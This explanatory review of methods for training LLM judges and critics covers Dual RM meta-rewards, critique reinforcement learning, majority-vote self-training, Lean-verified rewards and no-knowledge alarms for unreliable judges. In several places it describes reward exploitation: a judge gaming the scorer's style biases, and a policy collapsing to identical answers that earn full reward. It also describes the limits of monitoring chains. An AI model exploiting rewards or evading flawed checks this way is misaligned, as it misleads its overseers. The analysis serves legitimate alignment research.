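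## Scoring a judgement by what it does to the answer: Dual RM

In Meta-Rewarding and DeepSeekMath-V2, a model rates a judge's reasoning. Liang and colleagues designed Dual RM to avoid that step. Their judge criticises two answers, then rewrites both to act on its criticism. A discriminative reward model, here called the scorer, scores the answers before and after the rewrite. The judgement's "meta-reward" is calculated from those scores, because acting on sound criticism should produce better answers.

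### How a rubric earns its score

Liang and colleagues use "rubric" to mean a single criterion, such as factual precision or logical consistency. For each pair of answers, the judge proposes up to ten rubrics. For each rubric, it writes a judgement that compares the answers on that criterion and picks a winner, then revises each answer separately to fix the faults it has named. Ten rubrics therefore produce 20 rewritten answers. The scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2 in the main experiments, stays frozen throughout.

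Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores of the original answers, and ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ the scores of the rewritten ones. The researchers tried three ways of turning these numbers into a meta-reward, m. The Direct formula adds the scores of the rewritten answers:

$$m_{\text{direct}} = \hat{s}_1 + \hat{s}_2$$

The Relative formula measures how much the rewrite improved the answer that the judge had rejected:

$$m_{\text{relative}} = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_2 - s_2 & \text{if the judge prefers answer 1} \\ \hat{s}_1 - s_1 & \text{if the judge prefers answer 2} \end{cases}$$

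The Consistency formula gives the same improvement as long as the preferred answer still scores higher after both rewrites. If the rejected answer has overtaken it, the meta-reward is negative and equal in size to the gap between them:

$$m_{\text{consistency}} = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_2 - s_2 & \text{if the judge prefers answer 1 and } \hat{s}_1 > \hat{s}_2 \\ \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 & \text{if the judge prefers answer 1 and } \hat{s}_1 < \hat{s}_2 \\ \hat{s}_1 - s_1 & \text{if the judge prefers answer 2 and } \hat{s}_2 > \hat{s}_1 \\ \hat{s}_2 - \hat{s}_1 & \text{if the judge prefers answer 2 and } \hat{s}_2 < \hat{s}_1 \end{cases}$$

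Suppose the original answers score 12 and 8, and the judge tries three rubrics.

| Rubric | Preferred answer | Answer 1 after rewriting | Answer 2 after rewriting | Direct | Relative | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 14 | 11 | 25 | +3 | +3 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 13 | 23 | +5 | −3 |
| C | 2 | 13 | 14 | 27 | +1 | +1 |

Each formula ranks a different rubric first. Direct, which doesn't use the verdict, ranks C first because its rewrites have the highest total. Relative ranks B first because it raised the weaker answer by five points, although it made the stronger answer worse. Consistency ranks A first because it improved both answers and kept them in the order its verdict implied.

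The researchers compared the formulas on RewardBench, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. They ranked the rubrics for each pair by meta-reward and measured the judge's accuracy when it used only the rubric at each rank. The rubrics differed little in accuracy when taken in the order the judge had written them. Ranking them by meta-reward separated good rubrics from bad ones, and Consistency gave the smoothest decline in accuracy from top to bottom. A simple majority vote over the rubrics worked less well, improving accuracy on ordinary chat and safety questions but lowering it on reasoning and harder chat questions.

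Consistency can penalise a useful rubric, though. Suppose rubric D correctly prefers answer 1, leaves its score at 12, and fixes answer 2, raising its score from 8 to 13. D's criticism is very useful, but its meta-reward is 12 − 13 = −1, well below A's. The formula assumes that the better answer should stay ahead after both are improved, which may not be true when the weaker answer had one serious fault that was easy to fix.

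The formula also favours verdicts that agree with the scorer. When the judge tried 60 rubrics instead of 10, average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 93.2%. The longer list may have been more likely to contain the criterion that mattered. It would also nearly always produce a verdict that agreed with the scorer, which gets 96.4% on this benchmark by itself. Both effects probably contributed, and the experiment can't separate them.

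### From the meta-reward to a training signal

To train the judge with GRPO, Liang and colleagues combine the meta-reward with the human preference label. They first rescale the meta-rewards within each group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde{m}_i = \frac{m_i - \min_j m_j}{\max_j m_j - \min_j m_j}, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} \beta(\tilde{m}_i + 1) & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ \beta\,\tilde{m}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

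Here β is a scaling factor. In the example, the rescaled meta-rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.67 for C. If the label favours answer 1, A earns 2β, B earns β and C earns about 0.67β. A right verdict always earns at least β and a wrong one at most β, so the label still determines the order between right and wrong verdicts, while the order within each group depends on the scorer.

The effect on training is larger than it looks from these rewards. Under the usual rule, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, GRPO would give A and B an advantage of +0.71 each and C −1.41. With Dual RM's rewards, it gives A about +1.37, B −0.39 and C −0.98. (β has no effect because it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.) Training therefore makes B less likely, even though its verdict was right. This is a reasonable way to discourage right verdicts with bad reasons, provided the scorer is right that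 B's criticism led to worse answers.

If every verdict in a group matches the label, the usual rule produces no training signal, but Dual RM still ranks the judgements, using only the scorer's numbers. It also rescales any difference to the full range, so a gap of 0.1 points between the best and worst judgement counts as much as a gap of 10. Liang and colleagues sampled four judgements per group. If a judge is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, all four verdicts will be right in about half of the groups, and the scorer alone will determine what the judge learns from those groups. The share is probably higher, since verdicts on the same pair tend to agree.

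The label has even less influence in the other two versions of the method, whose selection rules, as the paper defines them, don't include it. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers kept the judgements with the highest meta-rewards as examples to imitate. For DPO, they paired judgements whose meta-rewards differed by more than 20 points on the scorer's scale.

### Gains from training and gains from the scorer

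Liang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the same public preference dataset that supplied most of RM-R1's training pairs. They tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which measures how well reward models detect subtle errors and resist style bias. The judge picked a single rubric itself in one setting, while in the other it wrote ten and the scorer picked the one with the highest meta-reward.

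| Judge | RewardBench, judge picks | RewardBench, scorer picks | RM-Bench, judge picks | RM-Bench, scorer picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.2 | – | 65.7 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.6 | 88.3 | 67.5 | 80.7 |
| DPO | 86.1 | 89.4 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 88.4 | 91.1 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

GRPO raised the judge's RewardBench score by 6.2 points when the judge worked alone. Most of the gain came from the harder chat questions, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 82.0%. Liang and colleagues say that the preferred answers to these questions tend to be shorter, and that a shift towards shorter answers hurts on ordinary chat, where accuracy fell by two points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a new preference for short answers.

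On RM-Bench, the fine-tuned judge beats the GRPO-trained judge by 80.7 to 77.4 when the scorer picks the rubric. The difference comes from maths and code. On code, the two judges are about equally accurate when they pick their own rubric, at 57.7% and 57.5%. When the scorer picks, the fine-tuned judge rises to 75.2% and the GRPO-trained one to 63.3%. The scorer can help only if the ten verdicts differ, so GRPO seems to have made the judge's verdicts on code more alike without making them more accurate. The researchers attribute the limited results on this benchmark to training on a single dataset.

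It is hard to tell how much the meta-reward contributed to these gains. The GRPO-trained judge scored 88.4 on RewardBench, higher than the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model (85.2) and the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge (85.7), both trained only to match labels. But those judges started from different base models, and another 8-billion-parameter judge in the same comparison, R3-Qwen3-8B, scored 88.8 on RewardBench and 81.4 on RM-Bench. The most informative comparison would train the same Qwen model on the same data with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, but the paper doesn't include it. Without it, we can't rule out that the human labels account for most of the improvement.

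Liang and colleagues also report that the skill transfers to images and video. They trained the judge on text-only comparisons and tested it on Omni-RewardBench, which has six categories with different mixtures of text, images and video. They give an average improvement of about four points, from 70.1 to 74.5, but 70.1 is the score of the fine-tuned judge, which did worse than the untrained one. The untrained judge scored 72.2, so the average gain over it is 2.3 points. The gain was 7.9 points in the text-only category and averaged 1.2 across the other five. People wrote the rubrics for both training and testing, so the experiment tests how well the judge applies good rubrics, not whether it can find them.

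### Swapping the scorer

If the scorer's choice is final, a bad scorer should lower the judge's accuracy. Liang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench by having five different scorers pick among the GRPO-trained judge's ten rubrics. Without a scorer, the judge's accuracy was 88.4%.

| Scorer | Accuracy of the scorer alone | Accuracy of the judge when the scorer picks the rubric |
|---|---|---|
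| Llama-3-Tulu-2-8B | 74.5 | 89.5 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V1 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 96.4 | 91.1 |

Even the weakest scorer, which is right 74.5% of the time, helped the judge a little. It would have pulled the judge down if picking a rubric amounted to copying the scorer's verdict, but it can't do much harm when most of the judge's ten verdicts agree. Most of the gain came from ordinary chat questions, where the scorer is 95.3% accurate and the judge rose from 92.2% to 96.0%. On the harder chat questions, where the scorer is only 59.2% accurate, the judge fell from 82.0% to 80.9%. Safety questions don't fit this pattern, because the scorer is only 61.6% accurate on them and the judge still gained almost a point. The paper doesn't report a majority vote over the trained judge's ten verdicts, so some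 of these small gains might be possible without a scorer.

The swap happened only at test time, after the judge had trained with the strongest of the five scorers, so the experiment doesn't show what the judge would have learned from a weak one. A scorer's mistakes matter more during training, because the judge can learn to repeat whatever the scorer wrongly rewards.

Going by the last row, someone who wants only a verdict on this kind of question would do better to use the best scorer alone. It picks the right one of two answers 96.4% of the time, whereas the judge, with the scorer's help, reaches 91.1% after writing ten judgements and 20 rewritten answers. The judge does give reasons a person can read, and it may cope better with unfamiliar material, but the paper gives no RM-Bench figure for the scorer alone, which would help to test this.

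Liang and colleagues suggest that meta-rewards can also measure the judge's confidence in each rubric. They convert the meta-rewards into shares that add up to 1, with a "temperature" setting that spreads the shares more evenly as it rises. In the worked example, rubric A gets 88% at a temperature of 1 and 51% at a temperature of 5. GRPO training raised the average share of the top rubric from 64% to 78% at a temperature of 1. But the shares depend on the scorer's numbers and the chosen temperature, and nobody has tested whether a rubric with a 78% share gives the right verdict 78% of the time.

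### Does the chain of checks end here?

Liang and colleagues write that Dual RM avoids the "Matryoshka Doll Problem". It does remove one level, since no model or person has to rate the judge's reasoning. Such ratings are scarce, and DeepSeek had to ask mathematicians to grade the verifier's analyses. A scorer that compares answers can instead learn from ordinary preference labels, which exist in the millions. Any improvement in ordinary reward models also carries over to Dual RM.

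The chain still ends at a trained model. Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from preference pairs labelled by people and by models guided by people, and nothing in Dual RM checks whether its scores are right. People also supply the labels for the GRPO reward. These labels come from the developer that built the scorer, so the labels and the scorer may share some biases. Liang and colleagues also count on a "data flywheel", in which "continuously collected" labels improve the scorer and a better scorer improves the judge, so the need for human annotation continues.

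The scorer also has to rate revisions that a judge wrote to satisfy a criticism, whereas reward models learn mostly from answers that people or models wrote in reply to a prompt. The scorer never reads the criticism, so persuasive reasoning can't sway it directly, which is an advantage over Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge. But the judge can still influence the score through the revisions. If the scorer overrates answers with headings and a friendly last line, a judgement that recommends adding them will earn a higher meta-reward, even if other faults mattered more. The label keeps such a judgement from beating one with the right verdict if its own verdict is wrong, but not if both verdicts are right.

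Whether this happens in practice is unknown. Liang and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on fixed benchmarks but did not train a policy on its verdicts, so they did not test the repair regress.

### The case from predictive coding

The researchers base their deeper argument on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects itself when a prediction fails. A person who reaches for a cup and misses can adjust without anyone having checked each thought behind the movement. On this view, a learner trained to predict accurately is safer than one trained to maximise a reward, because exploiting a flaw in the reward doesn't improve its predictions.

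This is a good argument for using outcomes. An observed event can end a chain of checks in a way another opinion can't, because the event doesn't depend on what the checkers believe. The argument also explains why one might ignore a judge's reasoning and look at its consequences.

Dual RM only loosely fits this description. The paper defines the meta-reward as the discrepancy between the improvement the judge expects and the change the scorer observes, and says that training minimises this prediction error. But the judge never outputs an expected amount of improvement, and none of the three formulas contains one. If a judge predicted a rise of three points and the answer rose by six, the prediction error would be larger than if it had risen by exactly three. Consistency instead gives the larger rise a larger reward, as long as the preferred answer stays ahead. The system therefore does try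 to obtain higher scores, despite the argument from predictive coding against doing so.

The Consistency formula still involves a kind of prediction, because the verdict implies which answer should score higher after the rewrites, and the formula penalises the judge when this turns out wrong. The verdict predicts only the direction of the difference, not its size. And unlike a hand missing a cup, which is a fact about the world, a three-point gain for a revised answer is the output of another trained model, which may be mistaken in the same way as the judge.

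### When a program scores the revision

The argument is stronger when a program can check the outcome. Several earlier methods train a critic in this way. The critic comments on an answer, a separate model revises the answer, and the critic earns a reward if the revision succeeds. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, CTRL, in which the answers are programs and a critique earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

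Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 7.9% of the problems in CodeContests on the first attempt. Revising in response to its own untrained critiques raised this only to 8.4%, but critiques from a CTRL-trained copy raised it to 11.8%, and to 16.2% after five rounds of criticism and revision. The same critic raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, more programs passed after revision with this critic, but 16.6% ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that trained critics also helped six coding agents with longer tasks, raising the share of software issues they resolved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

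Two other studies show why a judge needs rewards for both its verdicts and its critiques. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter critic on written critiques that had reached correct verdicts about maths solutions. The critic became much better at classifying solutions as right or wrong, but its critiques barely helped the policy fix its mistakes. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the critic's classification accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, while the policy's accuracy after revising its solutions was 15.0%, compared with 14.4% without a critique.

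Tang and colleagues then trained the critic with reinforcement learning. The critic earned 1 for a correct verdict. If it had correctly rejected a wrong solution, it also earned the share of eight revisions that reached the reference answer. Accuracy after revision rose to 21.2%, compared with 19.6% when they spent the same number of extra training steps on verdicts alone. The revision reward also helped on two other sets of contest problems, by 1.3 and 2.1 points. The gains are modest but come from the kind of controlled comparison that the Dual RM experiments lack.

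*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite weakness in rewarding only the revision. When the critic was rewarded whenever the revised answer was right, it became too cautious and tended to advise against changing anything, so right answers were kept but wrong ones went uncorrected. When the reward for correcting a wrong answer was five times the reward for leaving a right one intact, the critic became too aggressive and turned more right answers into wrong ones. Neither reward made the critic better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones.

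To solve this, Dual RM trains the critic on verdicts first and then on verdicts and revisions together. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a critic trained with CTRL's reward. The revised answers were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 46.1% for CTRL's reward and 36.9% with no critic. *ProCrit* (2026) combines the two rewards in a similar way for a critic that checks whether an image and its caption are sarcastic, and gives no credit for feedback that leads to no observable improvement.

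These results support the general design of Dual RM's GRPO reward, which also combines a verdict with the effect of a revision. They also suggest that the reward needs the human label, because a judge trained only on the effects of its revisions could learn to give helpful suggestions but poor verdicts.

All four training methods base the reward on checking the outcome against tests or a known answer, so a revision can't score higher just by being well written. The tests and the answer key can still be doubted. Xi and colleagues also tried their method on news summaries, which have no such check, and used Skywork-Reward-V2, the same scorer as in Dual RM. The critic rated each original summary from 1 to 10 and received a higher reward the closer its rating was to the scorer's rescaled score. Unlike Dual RM, this setup rewards an explicit numerical prediction, although the critic predicts the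 summary's quality rather than the size of the improvement.

The critic's average error fell from 2.8 points to 1.0, and the revised summaries scored 20.8 on the scorer's original scale, up from 19.7 for the first drafts. But the same scorer had also supplied the training reward. Once a reward model replaces the program, a higher score can't distinguish better summaries from better exploitation of the scorer.

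### Improvement that the critique did not cause

Even with a perfect scorer, a better revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, because a capable model may improve an answer simply by getting a second try. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critique by the share of revised answers that a model judge prefers to the original. Each critique leads to five revisions, and the judge compares each with the original in both orders. This method is the closest forerunner of Dual RM for open-ended tasks.

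The results give some support to scoring critiques by their effects. With critiques from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred the revision 70.8% of the time. Training the critic on another model's judgements of which critiques were better raised this to 72.3%, while training it on the effects of its critiques raised it to 81.1%. The test measured nearly the same thing as the reward based on effects, which gave that method an advantage, but GPT-4's separate ratings of the revised answers also favoured it. However, GPT-4 preferred the revision 72.6% of the time when models revised their own answers without the trained critic, so much of a critique's apparent effect may come from the revision itself.

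Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They had an 8-billion-parameter model revise its answers to writing tasks under several conditions, then scored the results out of 100 on the WritingBench benchmark.

| Feedback given to the model | Gain over the first draft |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
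| A critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded only for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for improvements it had asked for | +2.78 |

Revising without a critique brought almost half the gain of revising with the critic trained only on outcomes. In Dual RM, much of this effect should cancel out, because all the rubrics for a pair apply to the same two answers and benefit equally from the second try. Luck is harder to cancel out, because Dual RM rewrites each answer only once per rubric, whereas Yu and colleagues averaged over five revisions and Tang and colleagues over eight. A mediocre rubric can therefore finish first because one rewrite happened to go well.

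Kim and colleagues therefore have a large model read the original answer, the critique and the revision together. It assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. The last row of the table suggests that this gives credit more accurately, but it brings back the model that judges critiques, which Dual RM was meant to remove. To check that model, they had Claude Opus 4.8 re-score 800 revisions. The two models chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts, though they may share some biases. The advantage over the critic rewarded only for outcomes shrank once a policy had trained on the revisions, with scores of 75.96 and 75.63, so the simpler reward may be good enough for some purposes.

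Other recent work relies on human judgement or the preference label. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a meta-verifier on 12,000 pairs for which people had written critiques, then use it on another 48,000 that have only preference labels. The meta-verifier lists the points that a good critique of each pair should cover and marks each one as covered, missing or misstated. As in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judgement with the wrong verdict gets no reward for its reasoning. Dual RM can still reward such a judgement. In the worked example, rubric C reached the wrong verdict and earned two-thirds as much as rubric B, which reached the right one.

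*C2* (2026) trains one model to propose helpful rubrics and another to assess whether a rubric is valid before relying on it. Both are trained only on labels that show which answer people preferred, without human-written critiques or rubrics. This raised scores on RM-Bench by up to 6.5 points over judges trained on the same labels without rubrics. *C2* doesn't need to rewrite every answer, but it again depends on a trained model to decide which rubrics to trust.

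## Agreement between models in place of an answer key

Dual RM still needs a scorer trained on human labels. Checking whether answers agree takes much less work. A developer can ask one model the same question many times, or ask several models once, and treat the most common answer as correct. This works when the wrong answers differ from each other, as they can in maths, where a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. It fails when the same mistake occurs often enough to become the most common answer.

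### Majority vote as a reward

In majority-vote training, the policy writes several solutions to a problem and a program extracts the final answers. Each solution that gives the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way on three sets of problems, then tested it on separate contest problems. At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy. On two of the training sets, it matched training on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, it matched it at first and reached 75% of what training on the true answers eventually achieved, but accuracy began to collapse after 400 to 600 steps.

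By the end of training, the model was writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns full reward because identical answers always match the majority. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when, but this means the method needs true labels again.

Under GRPO, the pressure on a minority grows as the majority does. If a share v of the solutions gives the majority answer, the advantages are

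$$A_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

When four of eight solutions agree, the normalized rewards are +1 for those four and −1 for the others. When seven agree, the rewards are +0.38 and −2.65, so training pushes hard against the one solution that differs, even if it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority can reinforce itself in this way and finds that wrong majorities become much more common on harder problems. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), the chance that the most common answer was right fell almost linearly as its share of the votes shrank.

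*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that training on rewards a model derives from its own outputs succeeds early and later collapses. However, it finds that even wrong majority votes can improve reasoning, which is puzzling if each wrong vote teaches the model a wrong answer.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore matters little unless wrong votes on many problems push the parameters in the same direction.

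Let B be the number of problems in a batch and ε the share with a wrong majority. Let ρₑ measure how closely the errors' pushes align from one problem to the next, with 0 meaning that they are unrelated, and let ρ_g measure the same for the adjustments that true answers would produce. If an error's push is typically as large as a correct adjustment, the misdirected part of the update, as a fraction of the correct update, is

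$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}}$$

Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R falls from 22% with 256 problems in a batch to 12% with 1,024, because more data averages the errors out. If the errors share a direction, with ρₑ at 0.1, more data doesn't average them out, and R is 65% with 256 problems and 66% with 1,024.

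Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models before training. In all five, the expected update from majority votes pointed the same way as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. They then flipped some of the true rewards for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Flipping 20% at random left the direction intact, but flipping 20% by a rule based on length reduced the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one to 0.29, where 1 means they coincide. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Egashira and colleagues found a similar contrast between random and patterned errors.

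Even so, majority votes did not fully replace the true answers. After 20 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, had risen by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true answers. But the accuracy of its most common answer out of 64 had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more often, though it also corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard test problems whose majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct one afterwards, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

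Twenty steps are too few to show the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, but the explanation is consistent with it, because giving the same answer to every problem is an error that all problems share, and shared errors don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble where misconceptions are widespread or where training keeps returning to the same problems. Preference judgements seem especially prone to shared errors, because a bias towards long or confident answers would affect almost every comparison. The learned reward model that Wilson and colleagues tested did have errors that shared a direction, although the cosine between its update and the correct one was still 0.98 at the start of training.

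### A vote proposes and a proof decides

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to choose a candidate answer. The policy writes eight solutions, and the system tries to prove the most common answer in Lean. If it finds a proof, the solutions with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. If it doesn't, the answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to prove a right one, and a fallback reward called ResZero applies.

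Let aᵢ be the answer in solution i, â the majority answer and α its share of the solutions. Let δ be 1 if the system finds a proof and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r_i = \delta\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a] + (1-\delta)\,f_i, \qquad
f_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{if } a_i=\hat a \\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where **1**[aᵢ = â] is 1 for a majority solution and 0 for any other. The number zᵢ is the share of the other minority solutions that give the same answer as solution i, and z̄ is its average over the minority. The constant c, set to 0.01 in the experiments, controls the penalty on the majority. The fallback rewards always add up to zero.

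Suppose four solutions answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20, and the system finds no proof of 12. Each 15 has z = 2/3 and the 20 has z = 0, so the average over these four solutions is 0.5. The fallback rewards are −0.0025 for each 12, +0.086 for each 15 and −0.2475 for the 20. After GRPO standardises them, the advantages are −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. Training therefore makes 15 more likely and hardly changes the probability of 12. If seven solutions had agreed and one had differed, the one would have received +2.65 and each of the seven −0.38. Majority-vote training would give the same values with opposite signs.

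The runner-up is unverified, though. Chen and colleagues report that when the majority was wrong, roughly 78 to 85% of the groups contained no right solution, so the fallback usually promotes one wrong answer over another. It probably helps by keeping the answers varied. Under plain majority voting, the number of different answers per problem soon fell towards one, while under JURY-RL it stayed high.

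The researchers trained three models on 7,500 maths problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks of maths, code and general ability. The last three rows of the table show the results with a simpler fallback in place of ResZero.

| Reward | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
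| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.8 | 43.9 |
| No proof: nobody earns a reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| No proof: a random answer earns the reward | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| No proof: the majority earns the reward | 28.3 | 30.5 | 34.2 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training on the true answers. The two methods tied overall on the largest model, but JURY-RL averaged 46.9 on the five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.4 for training on the true answers. JURY-RL did better when the model had 4 to 16 attempts at each maths problem, solving 64.0% compared with 62.5%, which fits the idea that it preserves variety.

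The bottom row is odd. If the majority answer earns the reward whether or not the system finds a proof, the rule is the same as plain majority voting. Yet this version scored about seven points below plain majority voting on the largest model and four below it on the smallest. Either the implementation differed from the published rule, or two runs with the same reward can end that far apart, perhaps because one collapsed. If runs can vary that much, ResZero's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over giving no reward could also be luck.

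### What a proof checker settles

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. Because the kernel rejects any proof with a bad step, people have to trust the kernel but not the model that wrote the proof. For the narrow question of whether a proof establishes a formal statement, this comes very close to ending the trust regress. It also holds up during training, since confident prose doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof.

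Even so, 15.5% of the answers that JURY-RL's system accepted on the training problems were wrong, compared with 24.1% for the 72-billion-parameter judge. But the judge accepted more of the right answers, 96% compared with 88%. Chen and colleagues trace the wrong acceptances mainly to the steps before the proof, where one model translates each problem and its candidate answer into a Lean statement and another compares the translation with the original. About 12% of the translations that the second model approved were unfaithful on a set of 500 problems, and 18 to 20% were unfaithful on two outside test sets.

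One of their problems shows how a translation can go wrong. The task is to find the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive x and y with 3x + 4y < 72. The answer is 1152, at x = 8 and y = 6. The system proved this in Lean, while a model judge reached the wrong verdict. If the translation had left out the word "positive", the expression would have no maximum, because it grows without limit when x and y are large negative numbers. But Lean's main mathematical library defines the least upper bound of an unbounded set of real numbers as 0. Lean would therefore accept a valid proof that the answer is 0, and the policy would earn full reward for a wrong answer.

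The kernel can't detect this mistake, because the original question isn't part of its input. Another trained model checks the translation, so the regress returns there, in a smaller form. A person can compare a short formal statement with the question much faster than they can check a long proof. Most preference questions, such as which of two poems is better, have no formal statement to prove.

### Alarms that need no answer key

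Disagreement can be informative even when no answer can be proved correct. Corrada-Emmanuel writes that "infinite monitoring chains are inevitable" when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the experts on trust. His "no-knowledge alarms" can prove that something in such a chain is wrong, though they don't end it. The alarms work on counts of labels, so they suit judges, whose final output is often just "A", "B" or "tie", however complicated the answers being compared.

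Suppose two judges mark the same 10 yes-or-no items and disagree on 6. On each of those 6, exactly one judge is right, which gives 6 correct verdicts between them. On each of the other 4, both are right or both are wrong, which adds at most 8. The judges therefore have at most 14 correct verdicts out of 20. In general, if they disagree on D of n items,

$$\text{accuracy}_1 + \text{accuracy}_2 \le 2 - \frac{D}{n}$$

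Here the accuracies sum to at most 1.4, so the two judges can't both exceed 70%. If both are required to exceed 70%, at least one has failed. We can conclude this without seeing any right answers, but we can't tell which judge failed. The proof makes no assumption about whether the judges' errors are related.

Agreement between judges does not show that they are right. If two judges agree on all 10 items, they have the same accuracy, but it could be anything from 0 to 100%. A check that looks for disagreement will never flag two judges that make all the same mistakes.

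The same bound applies to human labels, even when ties are allowed, since two different verdicts can't both be right. Annotators who agree 80% of the time can't both be more than 90% accurate. This limit holds whether or not their errors are independent, whereas the earlier estimate of 89% for MT-Bench's annotators assumed independence. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes that anyone who publishes an answer key built from experts' votes should also report the highest accuracy that the experts' disagreements allow.

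An alarm can also use a separate accuracy requirement for each kind of item. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) had three models mark 281 arithmetic answers as correct or incorrect. They required each model to be right on more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 54 answers were actually incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as correct, so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 94 were actually correct. Both models could therefore meet it only if there were at most 146 answers in total. There were 281, so at least one of the two models must have failed the requirement.

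The answer key shows that Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo both failed. Mistral Large caught only 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 21 of the 44 correct ones. But pairing Mistral Large with the third model, Claude Haiku, did not set off the alarm, even though Mistral Large's marks were just as bad. So although an alarm proves a failure, the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the judges are reliable.

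### A published alarm that should not have sounded

The 2025 paper on no-knowledge alarms uses a smaller example with three possible verdicts. Two graders, GPT-4 and the majority vote of MT-Bench's developers, compared 25 pairs of answers and chose A, B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel considers all 351 possible totals of As, Bs and ties in the answer key and concludes that none of them would let both graders be more than 50% correct on each of the three verdicts.

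The paper reports how often each combination of verdicts occurred. Both graders chose A for 3 pairs, B for 10 and a tie for 3. One grader, here called the first, chose A for 2 pairs where the second chose B. The first also chose a tie for 6 pairs where the second chose B, and for 1 where the second chose A. Suppose the right verdict is A for all 5 pairs that the first grader marked A. Suppose also that it is a tie for the 3 pairs that both marked as ties and for 2 of the 6 that the first marked as a tie and the second marked B, and that it is B for the other 15.

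| Right verdict | Pairs | First grader correct | Second grader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |
| B | 15 | 10 (67%) | 14 (93%) |
| Tie | 5 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |

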